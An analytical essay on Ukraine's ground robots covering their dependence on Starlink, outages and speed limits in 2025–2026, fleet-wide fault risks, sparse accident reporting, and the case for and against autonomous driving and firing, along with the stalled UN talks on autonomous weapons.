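A Starlink outage is the most likely single cause of failure across Ukraine's fleet of ground robots. Crews use Starlink as their standard long-range link, and in 2025 it failed twice along the whole front. A similar failure would do more damage today, because robots now make more than ten times as many trips as they did in November 2025 and deliver most of the front-line supplies for some brigades.

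### The outages of 2025

At 10:41 p.m. on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down across the entire front. It was working again by about 1:05 a.m. Starlink's vice-president, Michael Nicolls, blamed the outage on internal software that operates the core network, according to *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Reuters, in Arab News, 2025).

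Fighting continued, but crews could see less. Brovdi wrote that they flew missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander told Reuters that his unit had to postpone several operations. Perepechko reports in *Starlink outage worldwide lasted for over 2 hours* that Brovdi called the outage the longest of the war and urged the army to diversify its links. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, wanted local networks that work without the internet. He said that the ability to fight is "practically gone" without a connection, although Brovdi's account suggests that he exaggerated.

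The second outage began at 7:28 a.m. on 15 September 2025. Starlink started to recover after 34 minutes and was partly stable by 10 a.m., according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline without internet* (2025). Ukrainian forces said the outage seriously complicated operations. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, gave no official cause at the time.

None of these reports mentions ground robots. That is weak evidence that the robots were unaffected, because there were few of them on the roads. A rough estimate is

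robots under way = missions per day × hours per mission ÷ 24.

In November 2025 the fleet completed about 97 missions a day. If each took 4.9 hours, the average for the Termit that made 18 sorties in a month, about 20 robots were out at any moment. There were probably fewer in July. The Kyiv Independent's count for October 2026 works out to about 1,000 missions a day, or roughly 200 robots out at once. An outage at night, when crews prefer to drive, would affect more than that. Robots with a working radio or cable could carry on, but the others would stop where they were, some of them in the open.

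A Starlink outage that stops ground robots might also make it harder for their crews to get help. The Insider describes Starlink as the main communications and command tool throughout the Ukrainian army, so one outage can stop a robot, cut the video from the drone above it and disconnect the driver from the unit that could send a tow.

### The speed limits of autumn 2026

A decision can disconnect many terminals at once, just as a fault can. On the night of 14 October 2026, terminals using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection above a certain speed. That speed varied between units from 72 to 161 km/h at first, and was about 160 km/h from the next day, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Reuters' sources said the instruction came from the White House, while SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, said the US government controlled the service.

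Ground robots were too slow to reach this limit, since 10 km/h is far below even the lowest threshold. A slow robot would also cope better with a brief loss of contact. LB.ua's *Наскільки Сили оборони України залежні від Starlink і які альтернативи є натомість* (2026) reports that aircraft flying at 110 to 120 km/h could lose contact for 10 to 20 seconds. At 120 km/h, an aircraft covers almost 670 metres in 20 seconds with nobody in full control. A ground robot that kept rolling at 10 km/h would cover about 56 metres, and one set to stop after a short time without contact would halt almost at once.

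Some robots may have lost their links anyway. Units told Oboronka, a Ukrainian defence outlet, that ordinary Starlink terminals also malfunctioned, disrupting some supply runs by ground robots and bomber drones. Oboronka's report, carried in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), is the clearest published claim that a Starlink disruption affected ground robots, but it doesn't give the number of robots. Vadym Kushnikov, an analyst at Militarnyi, told LB.ua that he had received no reports of failed missions on the civilian service. Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions complicate work of interceptors* reports that defence ministry sources said the restrictions reduced front-line logistics, though they may have meant supplies carried by air.

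Kyiv reported on 24 October that the service was working again at speeds above 400 km/h. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine* reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said in November that the limits had returned, which SpaceX denied. Two soldiers confirmed to Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, that the limits were still in place in mid-November. A lower speed limit, or a limit in particular areas, could stop ground robots too. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, an electronic warfare expert, told LB.ua that a terminal automatically stops transmitting if it leaves its permitted zone.

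Robots can also slow one another's connections when Starlink is working normally. Khrapchynskyi explains that each satellite beam has a fixed capacity, shared by all the terminals in the area it covers. When many units gather in one area, every connection there slows, and the network gives priority to terminals on more expensive plans. A crew's video might deteriorate because a neighbouring brigade had started an operation, and the crew might have no way of knowing why. In Perrow's theory, such hidden links are a sign of interactive complexity.

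A second satellite network would reduce this dependence, but it would be expensive. LB.ua reports that a terminal for OneWeb, a British network, costs about €7,000, compared with $700 for Starlink equipment and its monthly fee. OneWeb's terminals are also bulkier and heavier. For a robot that costs around $10,000, a spare radio is a much more realistic backup. Kushnikov thinks predictions that everything would collapse without Starlink are exaggerated, because other methods exist, though they are more expensive and harder to set up.

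### How much do the front lines depend on robots?

Ground robots handle 70% of front-line logistics in the 3rd Assault Brigade, according to a colonel cited by the Lowy Institute. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, they handle up to 90% of deliveries, according to War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. Both units adopted robots early and enthusiastically, so they probably depend on them more than most units do.

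Claims about the whole army are less credible. The Small Wars Journal puts robots' share of front-line logistics at roughly 80%. UNIAN's *Командир Третьего корпуса Билецкий в комментарии The Guardian*, a summary of a Guardian article, puts it at 90% and mentions about 7,000 missions in January 2026. If robots had carried 90% of the army's supplies that month, the 31,398 missions in October would mean that front-line consumption had roughly quadrupled, assuming similar loads. It is much more likely that robots took over work that people, trucks and aircraft were still doing in January.

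The 3rd Assault Brigade's tonnage is a better measure of how hard robots would be to replace. War on the Rocks reports that the brigade's robots delivered 300 tonnes in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. That is about 10 tonnes a day. If the robots stopped, soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would have to make 500 trips a day through the kill zone, or heavy cargo drones carrying 10 kilograms each would have to make 1,000 flights.

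No brigade would try to replace all of it, because some of the load is construction material, which can wait. If a fifth of the cargo were urgent, the brigade would need 100 trips on foot or 200 flights a day, which is dangerous and difficult but perhaps possible for a short time. Cutting consumption is therefore an important source of slack that doesn't require another vehicle.

War on the Rocks reports that cargo drones already deliver nearly all the food, water and ammunition to some positions at the very front. But drones cannot always replace ground robots. The 128th Brigade's drone crews depend on robots to bring them the parcels they fly to the infantry, so without robots they would soon have nothing to deliver.

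Bomber drones on supply runs can fail at the same time as the robots because both use ordinary Starlink terminals. One pilot told Oboronka that during the October disruption his crew's first drone kept working despite a faulty connection, but the second, which was the last they had, lost contact within minutes.

Soldiers on foot don't need Starlink, but War on the Rocks cites cases in which they had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Kirichenko writes that Russian fibre-optic drones have pushed the kill zone deep into the Ukrainian rear and caused supply shortages. As a route becomes more dangerous for people, a unit needs robots more and is less able to rely on people to replace them.

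### An hour, a day or a week without robots

Units have good reason not to publish how much each position keeps in stock, so outsiders mostly have to infer the effect of a stoppage. Suppose four soldiers hold a position, each uses 5 kilograms of food and water a day, and each delivery brings their stock up to 100 kilograms, enough for five days. If a robot normally comes every three days, they have between two and five days' supply left when the robots stop.

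| Stoppage | Supplies (inference) | Wounded soldiers (inference) | Robots already at the front (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | Almost no effect | Serious for anyone already on a robot or bleeding heavily | Some stand in the open without a link |
| A day | Food and water last, but a busy drone crew may run out of charged batteries | Units postpone evacuations or send people | A machine-gun robot serviced every 48 hours may run out of ammunition or power |
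| A week | The position needs deliveries by air or on foot, or has to withdraw | More soldiers die waiting or carry one another out | Any position held only by a robot is probably empty |

A unit with spare capacity can catch up quickly after a short stoppage. The 128th Brigade's robot squad usually makes about half the runs it could, so it could make up for one missed night on the next. After a lost week, it would need a full week at maximum effort, and every night would have to be safe enough to drive.

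This slack will shrink if robots take over all the work. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026) reports that the defence ministry wants robots to carry 100% of front-line supplies. If the ministry succeeds, fewer soldiers will be exposed on ordinary days, but units that no longer drive or walk the routes may lose the vehicles, drivers and local knowledge they would need when robots stop. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots already carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026), the commander of a robot unit in the Khartiia Corps, call sign "Mathematician", said that the Ukrainian army "cannot exist now" without robots. He may overstate the importance of his own unit's work, but his remark suggests that some commanders no longer regard the older methods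 as a real substitute.

### Could many robots share the same fault?

More than 200 Ukrainian manufacturers supply ground robots, according to War on the Rocks, and the ministry approved 67 new models in the first half of 2026. A weak axle or a bug in one maker's software should therefore affect only part of the fleet. No public report describes a technical fault that disabled many models at once, although the army would have reason to keep such a fault secret.

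The number of models overstates the protection if a few of them dominate. Suppose a fault appears in one robot, picked at random, and every robot of the same model has it. The average share of the fleet affected is then

s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …,

where each *s* is one model's share of the fleet. With ten equally common models, the result is 10%. If one model makes up half the fleet and ten others have 5% each, the result is 27.5%, even though there is an extra model. A single battalion may be worse off than the army as a whole, because units choose their own equipment and may prefer one model that their drivers and mechanics know.

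Different robots may also contain the same parts. If half the makers bought the same motor controller or radio modem, a fault in it could stop half the fleet. War on the Rocks credits common standards with letting the makers supply what increasingly works as a single fleet, and recommends standard controls and components. These add slack by making it easier to swap drivers and repair robots with parts from wrecked ones, but they also mean that one bad batch or update could affect more robots.

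Shared settings are a less visible risk. If a brigade sets every robot to stop after half a second without a command, a one-second network interruption stops them all. If it sets them all to keep going for ten seconds, the same interruption could send several into ditches. A unit can reduce the danger by trying new software or settings on one robot for a few nights before installing them on the rest. But when Russian jammers change frequency, commanders may feel they can't wait, and then every robot gets the same untested change.

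### Why are there so few accident reports?

There appears to be no well-documented public case of a Ukrainian or Russian ground robot running away, injuring its own side or firing at someone by mistake. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors news of AI incidents. Its entry *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026) covers the 45-day machine-gun mission, and *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Combat Robot Engages and Injures Russian Soldier* (2026) covers a robot that fired at a Russian soldier. The OECD counts both as incidents because the robots caused harm, but both robots did what their crews wanted.

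Several things probably keep accidents out of the record. Armies rarely announce that their own weapons have hurt their soldiers. Ukraine's system rewards successful missions, so a crew gains nothing by logging a failure. Wrecks often lie where nobody can examine them, and a robot that drove into a minefield after a software error looks much like one that its operator steered there by mistake. A Russian drone may also destroy a stranded robot before anyone finds out why it stopped.

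A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. If no serious accidents appear among a number of missions, the highest accident rate that remains reasonably likely, at 95% confidence, is about

3 ÷ (number of missions × share of accidents that become public).

Ukraine logged about 171,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first ten months of 2026. If every serious accident were made public, the rate would probably be below one in 57,000 missions. If only one serious accident in a hundred were made public, the rate could be as high as one in 570, or 300 accidents. The mission count also excludes combat, where mistaken identity is the greatest danger.

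Some armed robots do work close to their own infantry. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), a soldier called Mengel describes an operation near Huliaipole in which Ukrainian soldiers followed an armed robot and took the surrendering Russians prisoner. His unit also uses robots in mixed groups to clear settlements. A gun that turned the wrong way in such operations could hit Ukrainian soldiers within a second. Nothing in Mengel's account suggests this has happened, but these operations leave much less room for error than a supply run along an empty road.

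### Do accidents start with the software developers?

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding argues that accident theorists concentrate on what armed forces do with a system after receiving it, although developers and procurement officials make many of the dangerous decisions years earlier. He criticises the "waterfall" method, in which developers write the requirements, design the software, build it and test it in that order. Soldiers try the software near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. The finished system may have a confusing display, a hazard that nobody thought of, or a known fault that nobody fixes.

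One of his examples is an American Patriot battery that failed to intercept a missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The missile killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer tracked targets less accurately the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. A similar fault could affect ground robots if their developers tested them for a few hours and soldiers left them on for days.

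Ding also examines the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings during combat to find out. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued during development for an indicator of altitude change. He recalled that the navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

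In Ukraine, by contrast, units order robots directly from manufacturers, and soldiers at the front tell engineers immediately what went wrong, according to UNIAN's summary of the Guardian. Brave1 regularly tests robots in near-combat conditions and passes on soldiers' comments, as Censor.NET reports in *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). If Ding is right, Ukrainian robots should have fewer faults that users know about and developers ignore. Nobody outside the army can check this without an accident record.

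Close contact works best for problems that soldiers meet often, such as mud or a weak antenna. Suppose a dangerous fault appears once in 10,000 missions. A unit that makes two runs a day would see it about once every 14 years. The whole fleet, at about 1,000 missions a day, would see it about every ten days. But if 200 makers each supplied an equal share of the fleet, each would hear of it only about once every five and a half years. Variety limits how far a fault can spread, but makes a rare fault harder to recognise unless makers share accident reports.

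A defender of Perrow could reply that good contact between users and developers removes foreseeable faults but leaves surprising interactions. Ding gives some evidence for this himself. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, and a battery shot down an American F/A-18 after this happened. Ding accepts that this was fairly unpredictable and fits Perrow's theory. He also accepts that the *Vincennes* had a complex, tightly coupled system. The ship's crew had about four minutes between detecting the airliner and firing.

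The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Perrow would probably not count Dhahran as a normal accident, because a known fault went uncorrected. Ding suggests that poor development can make a system more complex and more tightly coupled. Ding's theory better explains how a fault gets into a robot, while Perrow's better explains how much else fails as a result.

Soldiers can't influence Starlink as directly as they can influence equipment made in Ukraine. A driver can ask a local workshop to move an antenna, but can't inspect SpaceX's internal software or test its next update. SpaceX does sometimes respond quickly. In early 2026 it took about a week to introduce a speed limit that Ukraine had requested to stop Russian drones. But several Ukrainian units didn't know about the limit and lost their own drones. According to Volodymyr Stepanets, who founded a Ukrainian community of Starlink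 users, SpaceX had no technical way to lift the limit only for approved Ukrainian terminals. Soldiers' feedback could not have prevented the July 2025 outage, but a robot with a second, independent link could have kept moving during it.

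## Do jamming and a shortage of soldiers push toward unsupervised operation?

Jamming and a shortage of soldiers are good reasons to let ground robots drive themselves through short gaps in the control link. They are weaker reasons to let robots drive whole routes unsupervised, and weaker still to let them fire unsupervised. When Russian forces lost Starlink in February 2026, their operators reportedly moved closer to the robots instead of leaving them to drive alone.

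### The argument for machines that act alone

The argument for unsupervised operation is that an operator cannot steer a jammed robot, and an army short of soldiers cannot spare an operator for every robot. A robot that finds its own way and picks its own targets would solve both problems.

Developers and soldiers make this case in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, says that one operator could control strikes on several targets at once. Operators could also work further from the front, which matters because Rubicon, a Russian drone centre, prioritises attacking them. Better software would let less skilled pilots hit their targets. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, predicted that Ukraine would have to win the race for full autonomy by 2027.

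Danylo Tsvok heads the Defence AI Centre, which Ukraine's defence ministry set up in March 2026. He told AP (2026) that AI was "about our survival" against a larger enemy and that "the future belongs to autonomous systems". He expected Ukraine to use more ground robots soon, and thought that closely connected weapons and software could secure whole front lines within three to five years. But he also said, "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield." LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026), an interview at the centre, describes its approach as "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each use of force.

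Tsvok sees speed as another source of pressure. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, quotes him as saying that the side whose system has more data and understands it better will gain the advantage. According to a Ukrainian summary of the interview, he accepts that machines may one day propose decisions faster than people can make them. An operator who approves proposals without time to check them provides little supervision. This is already a concern for guns that shoot at drones, but much less so for a supply robot moving at 10 km/h.

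Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, told the Kyiv Security Forum on 23 April 2026 that both sides had got about as much as they could from existing ways of controlling drones, so adding more drones would no longer be decisive, according to 24 Kanal. He said Ukraine needed systems that could identify targets and manoeuvre by themselves, and that it already had some that would soon surprise the enemy. Another report of the speech adds that they would do this without an operator, but that may be the reporter's paraphrase. Neither report mentions ground robots or explains who would authorise a shot. The Droid TW's software already identifies people and vehicles while an operator decides whether to fire, so the systems Budanov described could still leave that decision to a human.

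Mykhailo Fedorov's plans could also be carried out with remotely controlled robots. In September 2026 Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, launched the "Army of Robots" initiative. According to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026), it aims to put a humanoid robot into combat within six months and to take a Russian position without infantry within a year.

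### What happened when Russia lost Starlink?

Russian forces had to look for alternatives to Starlink in February 2026. According to the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov in UNN's *Russian troops are looking for alternatives to Starlink at the front*, they were trying Wi-Fi bridges, which send data between two fixed antennas, mobile phone networks, and the Russian satellite services Yamal and Express. He said positions at the very front and mobile drone crews had no working replacement.

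The evidence about ground robots comes from one Ukrainian officer, the commander of the Signum battalion. In a live stream on 10 March, he said that soldiers on the ground now accompanied many Russian robots. The military news site ArmyInform reported his remarks. Euromaidan Press relayed them and added that Russian operators had to use handheld infantry consoles.

This is thin evidence. The commander reported only about two dozen Russian robots destroyed, and he had reason to emphasise the enemy's difficulties. Soldiers near a robot might also be guarding or unloading it. The defence ministry's count of Russian robots hit by Ukrainian drones does fit his account. It more than halved between January and March, and Russia may have used fewer robots after losing Starlink, its best link. But the count had fully recovered by August, so if the loss of Starlink caused the fall, Russia had found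 other links by then or accepted the danger to its operators.

If the commander was right, Russian units probably had several reasons for choosing consoles over self-driving software. They already had consoles and soldiers who could use them. A self-driving robot needs suitable cameras, a computer and tested software, and often a fresh scan of the route. Only about a month passed between the loss of Starlink and the live stream. Ukraine's Lava regiment announced its first largely self-driven supply run almost eight months after that, and it had a software company's help.

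An operator close to the robot is also very hard to jam. Suppose the operator is 100 metres from the robot, an equally powerful jammer is two kilometres away, and both signals travel through open air. Then

operator's signal ÷ jamming = (2,000 m ÷ 100 m)² = 400.

The operator's commands would reach the robot 400 times as strong as the noise. The nearby operator can also see the ground directly, notice the robot tilting, and push it out of a rut.

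But the operator then faces much of the danger that the robot was supposed to remove. A soldier walks at about 5 km/h, so escorting a robot for 10 kilometres takes two hours instead of the one hour the robot would need alone. This gives drone pilots twice as long to find the robot and the soldier beside it.

The Russian case mainly shows how an army copes in the first weeks after losing a link, when it has to use the equipment it already has. A permanent loss might still lead an army to develop self-driving robots, especially if many of the escorts died.

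### How jamming sped up automatic guidance in the air

Aerial drones provide a longer test than ground robots. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes a race since at least mid-2023 to give drones machine vision. The pilot chooses a target, and the software stores its image and follows it. Ukraine wanted this because its drones were losing their signal before they reached their targets.

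Early versions of machine-vision guidance were unreliable. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Both armies turned to fibre-optic cables, which were simpler and ready to use. So even in the air, the first widely used alternative for countering jamming kept the pilot in control. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer still called the guidance software "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

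The software had improved by 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a test in which drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

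Two hits in three is not a demanding standard. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of passing is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A drone that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time passes about 78% of the time. If all seven companies' drones had hit only half the time, there would have been about a 6% chance that six or more passed. The systems were therefore probably better than that, but not necessarily close to perfect. The test also does not show how they cope with smoke, decoys or friendly vehicles.

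The ministry also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it doesn't give the starting number or say what share of all strikes these make up. It says a person still decides to carry out each strike.

The headline of an October 2026 Radio Svoboda report on AI in the Ukrainian army includes the phrase "already without an operator". A speaker quoted in the report describes software that spots a target a kilometre away, before the person can see it, and marks it with a square. If a pilot then approves the target and the drone flies the last stretch alone, both the headline and the ministry could be right. But a pilot who cannot see what is inside the square has to rely on the software to identify it.

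### Did drones kill without supervision near Chasiv Yar?

In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the researcher Gerald Mako discusses a report published on 10 June about a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten Ukrainian drones supposedly cut their own links, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks. The developers called this "Terminator mode".

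The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who may benefit from a reputation for advanced technology. Ukraine has not confirmed it, and it conflicts with the Euromaidan Press article. The reporter interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers and analysts and concluded that no weapon could yet navigate and then find, select and strike a target without a person. But the interviewees might not have known about a secret test, or might not have wanted to discuss it.

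ISW cites a similar claim about Russia from a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, who examined Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six in May 2025. The drones reportedly chose their own targets and struck without an operator's approval, and Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day. This claim too is hard to check, because software that can attack without approval looks the same in a wreck whether or not Russia used it that way.

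If either claim is true, the technical step from automatic guidance to unsupervised killing is small for an aerial drone. Neither claim involves ground robots.

### Which reasons carry over to the ground?

Jamming affects both kinds of machine, but the software has to do far more on the ground.

| | Attack drone on its final approach | Ground robot on a supply run |
|---|---|---|
| Time without an operator | About 18 seconds for 500 m at 100 km/h | Two hours for 20 km at 10 km/h |
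| Main task | Keep the target in the picture | Find a position, judge the ground and steer around obstacles |
| If it waits for the link | A quadcopter soon runs out of power | It can stand still, though a drone may find it |
| After a successful mission | The drone has destroyed itself | The crew can use the robot again |

The robot would have to act alone for 400 times as long as the drone. A drone that has lost its signal would probably crash, so its pilot risks little by letting the software take over. But a ground robot might be safe if it stopped, so its crew could lose a machine unnecessarily by letting the software drive it.

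Cost is a weaker objection to autonomy on the ground than in the air, because a ground robot usually makes more than one trip. Euromaidan Press reports that neither side wants to put expensive computers into machines it expects to lose. But if the extra sensors and computer cost $1,000, they add $500 per trip to a robot that survives two trips and about $33 per trip to one that survives 30. The extra weight also matters less for a ground robot than for an aircraft.

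The manpower argument applies to both, but software replaces only some of the people on a ground-robot mission. Somebody still has to load the robot, take it to its starting point, charge its batteries and repair it. A rough calculation shows how many drivers it might free. In October 2026 the Ukrainian fleet completed about 1,000 missions a day. If each took 4.9 hours, as for one much-used Termit, and each driver worked eight hours, then

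drivers on duty per day = 1,000 × 4.9 ÷ 8 ≈ 610.

If one dispatcher could supervise five self-driving robots, the army would need about 120 people instead, a saving of about 490. Running the robots unsupervised would save only those remaining 120. The true numbers are larger because many crews have two people and need days off, but supervised self-driving would still provide about four-fifths of the total saving.

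Replacing soldiers on foot saves much more, because it takes about eight of them to carry one robot's load. The army gets that benefit whether a person or software steers. A shortage of soldiers is therefore a strong reason to use ground robots and a fairly strong one to let them steer themselves, but it adds little to the case for leaving them unsupervised. It would add more if skilled operators became much scarcer than other soldiers, for example because Russia killed many operators.

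### What else can a crew do about a lost link?

A crew has several ways to deal with jamming before it needs a robot that completes its mission alone.

| Response | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Move the operator closer | Danger to the operator | Direct radio reaches only about 2 km near the ground |
| Use a fibre-optic cable | A spool, and usually a new cable for each trip | The cable can snag, especially on a shared return route |
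| Add a relay or a second kind of radio | More equipment, and sometimes another crew | One jammer or a loss of power may disable several links |
| Stop and wait | Time, and more danger in the open | A wounded passenger may not be able to wait |
| Drive alone through a short gap | Cameras, a computer and testing | The software may miss a new crater or a mine |
| Drive the whole route alone | The same, plus a detailed map | Nobody can help when the robot gets stuck |

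The first three keep a person in contact with the robot. They cost money or put people at risk, but a crew can combine them, and none requires software that can interpret terrain. The harder choice is whether the robot should stop or drive on when all three have failed.

That choice depends on how long the link will be down. Suppose a robot stops in the open and could regain its signal by driving 100 metres. If its software needs help every 1.4 kilometres on average, as in one of the better research tests, it has about a 7% chance of getting stuck on the way. Suppose also that drones give it an even chance of surviving a two-hour trip and that every minute is equally dangerous. Then

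chance of losing it while waiting = 1 − 0.5^(minutes ÷ 120).

This reaches 7% after about 13 minutes, so the crew should let the robot wait if it expects the signal back sooner and drive on if it expects a longer outage. If the robot is under trees, where the danger is a quarter as great, the limit rises to about 50 minutes. These figures slightly favour waiting, because a crew can sometimes recover a stuck robot.

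Crews rarely know how long jamming will last. They could set the robot to wait for several minutes, try to cross the jammed area at low speed, and stop again if it meets something it doesn't recognise. The robot would be driving unsupervised, but over a short distance and within limits people had set. UNIAN's report on the Lava mission suggests that self-driving would be especially useful for evacuating the wounded, when waiting is most dangerous. Tipping over would also do the most harm during an evacuation, so crews might have to adjust the setting for each patient.

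Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, defend a similar approach in general terms. They argue that demands for "meaningful human control" assume a person who manages every detail, and they prefer a model based on how commanders direct soldiers. The commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the subordinate decides how to carry out the task. This suits a supply robot fairly well, because its crew can specify the road, the speed and where it must stop. But a soldier can notice that an order no longer makes sense, and the paper gives a mixed assessment of how far machines can meet the principles behind this style of command.

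### Why driving through a gap differs from firing through one

At 10 km/h, a robot drives 100 metres in 36 seconds. In that time, a machine gun that fires 500 rounds a minute can fire 300. If a supply robot makes a mistake while the link is down, its crew will probably lose the robot and its cargo. An armed robot that mistakes its own side's soldiers for the enemy may kill several before the link returns.

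Because its wheels and gun can have separate lost-link settings, an armed robot could drive itself back to the last place with a signal while its gun stayed locked. The main drawback would be that it could not defend itself or nearby infantry until the link returned. That matters when an FPV drone attacks, but much less when the possible target is a person at the edge of a tree line, because a wrong shot cannot be undone and the robot is only a machine.

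Unreliable target recognition is another reason for caution. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to find targets that human pilots could see. Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, said his software identified Russian targets with more than 80% certainty. That figure is the software's own confidence, which may differ from its accuracy. Even if the software were right 80% of the time, one identification in five would be wrong. That error rate might be tolerable in software that points out possible targets to a pilot, but it would be very dangerous in a gun that fired without approval.

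A machine that fires without a link also leaves less evidence. Mako points out that there may be no video or operator's log, which makes it hard to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. Makers could store video on the robot, but the record would be lost if the robot burned or the enemy captured it.

### What rules apply?

The main international debate is about firing. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A supply robot that drives itself through jamming falls outside this definition, however little supervision it has. So does an armed robot that drives itself but waits for an operator to choose the target and approve each shot.

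The ordinary laws of war already apply to any armed robot. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties are hard to meet if the person who switches on a weapon does not know whom, when or where it will attack. Mines have separate rules under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980.

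Ukraine's stated principle is that a person decides to strike. Mako also writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, but this cannot fully describe current practice, because the ministry has recommended buying drones that steer themselves into their targets. The principle covers the decision to attack and lets software steer the drone in the last seconds of flight. The government could change this policy, perhaps quickly if Russia gained an advantage from automatic fire.

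Russia opposes new international restrictions and argues that existing humanitarian law is enough, according to The Insider. Russia is keeping open the option of letting ground robots fire without approval, though this doesn't mean that they do so now.

A UN group of government experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be binding. Its draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported in March. States could disagree about how much control that wording requires over a jammed robot. RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations removed the draft's requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Ukrainian operators say they already do this check.

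The convention's members then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next, and most wanted to negotiate a binding agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, also blames the United States. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian, in RBC-Ukraine's summary, thought the American delegation was looking for a compromise, although it too refused a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol or were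 open to one.

Under the final text, agreed early on 21 November, states are to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

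The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so Russia could also block a binding protocol in 2028. Until then, whether an armed ground robot in Ukraine waits for a person's approval will depend mainly on each army's policy, its reading of existing law, and the settings its crews choose.
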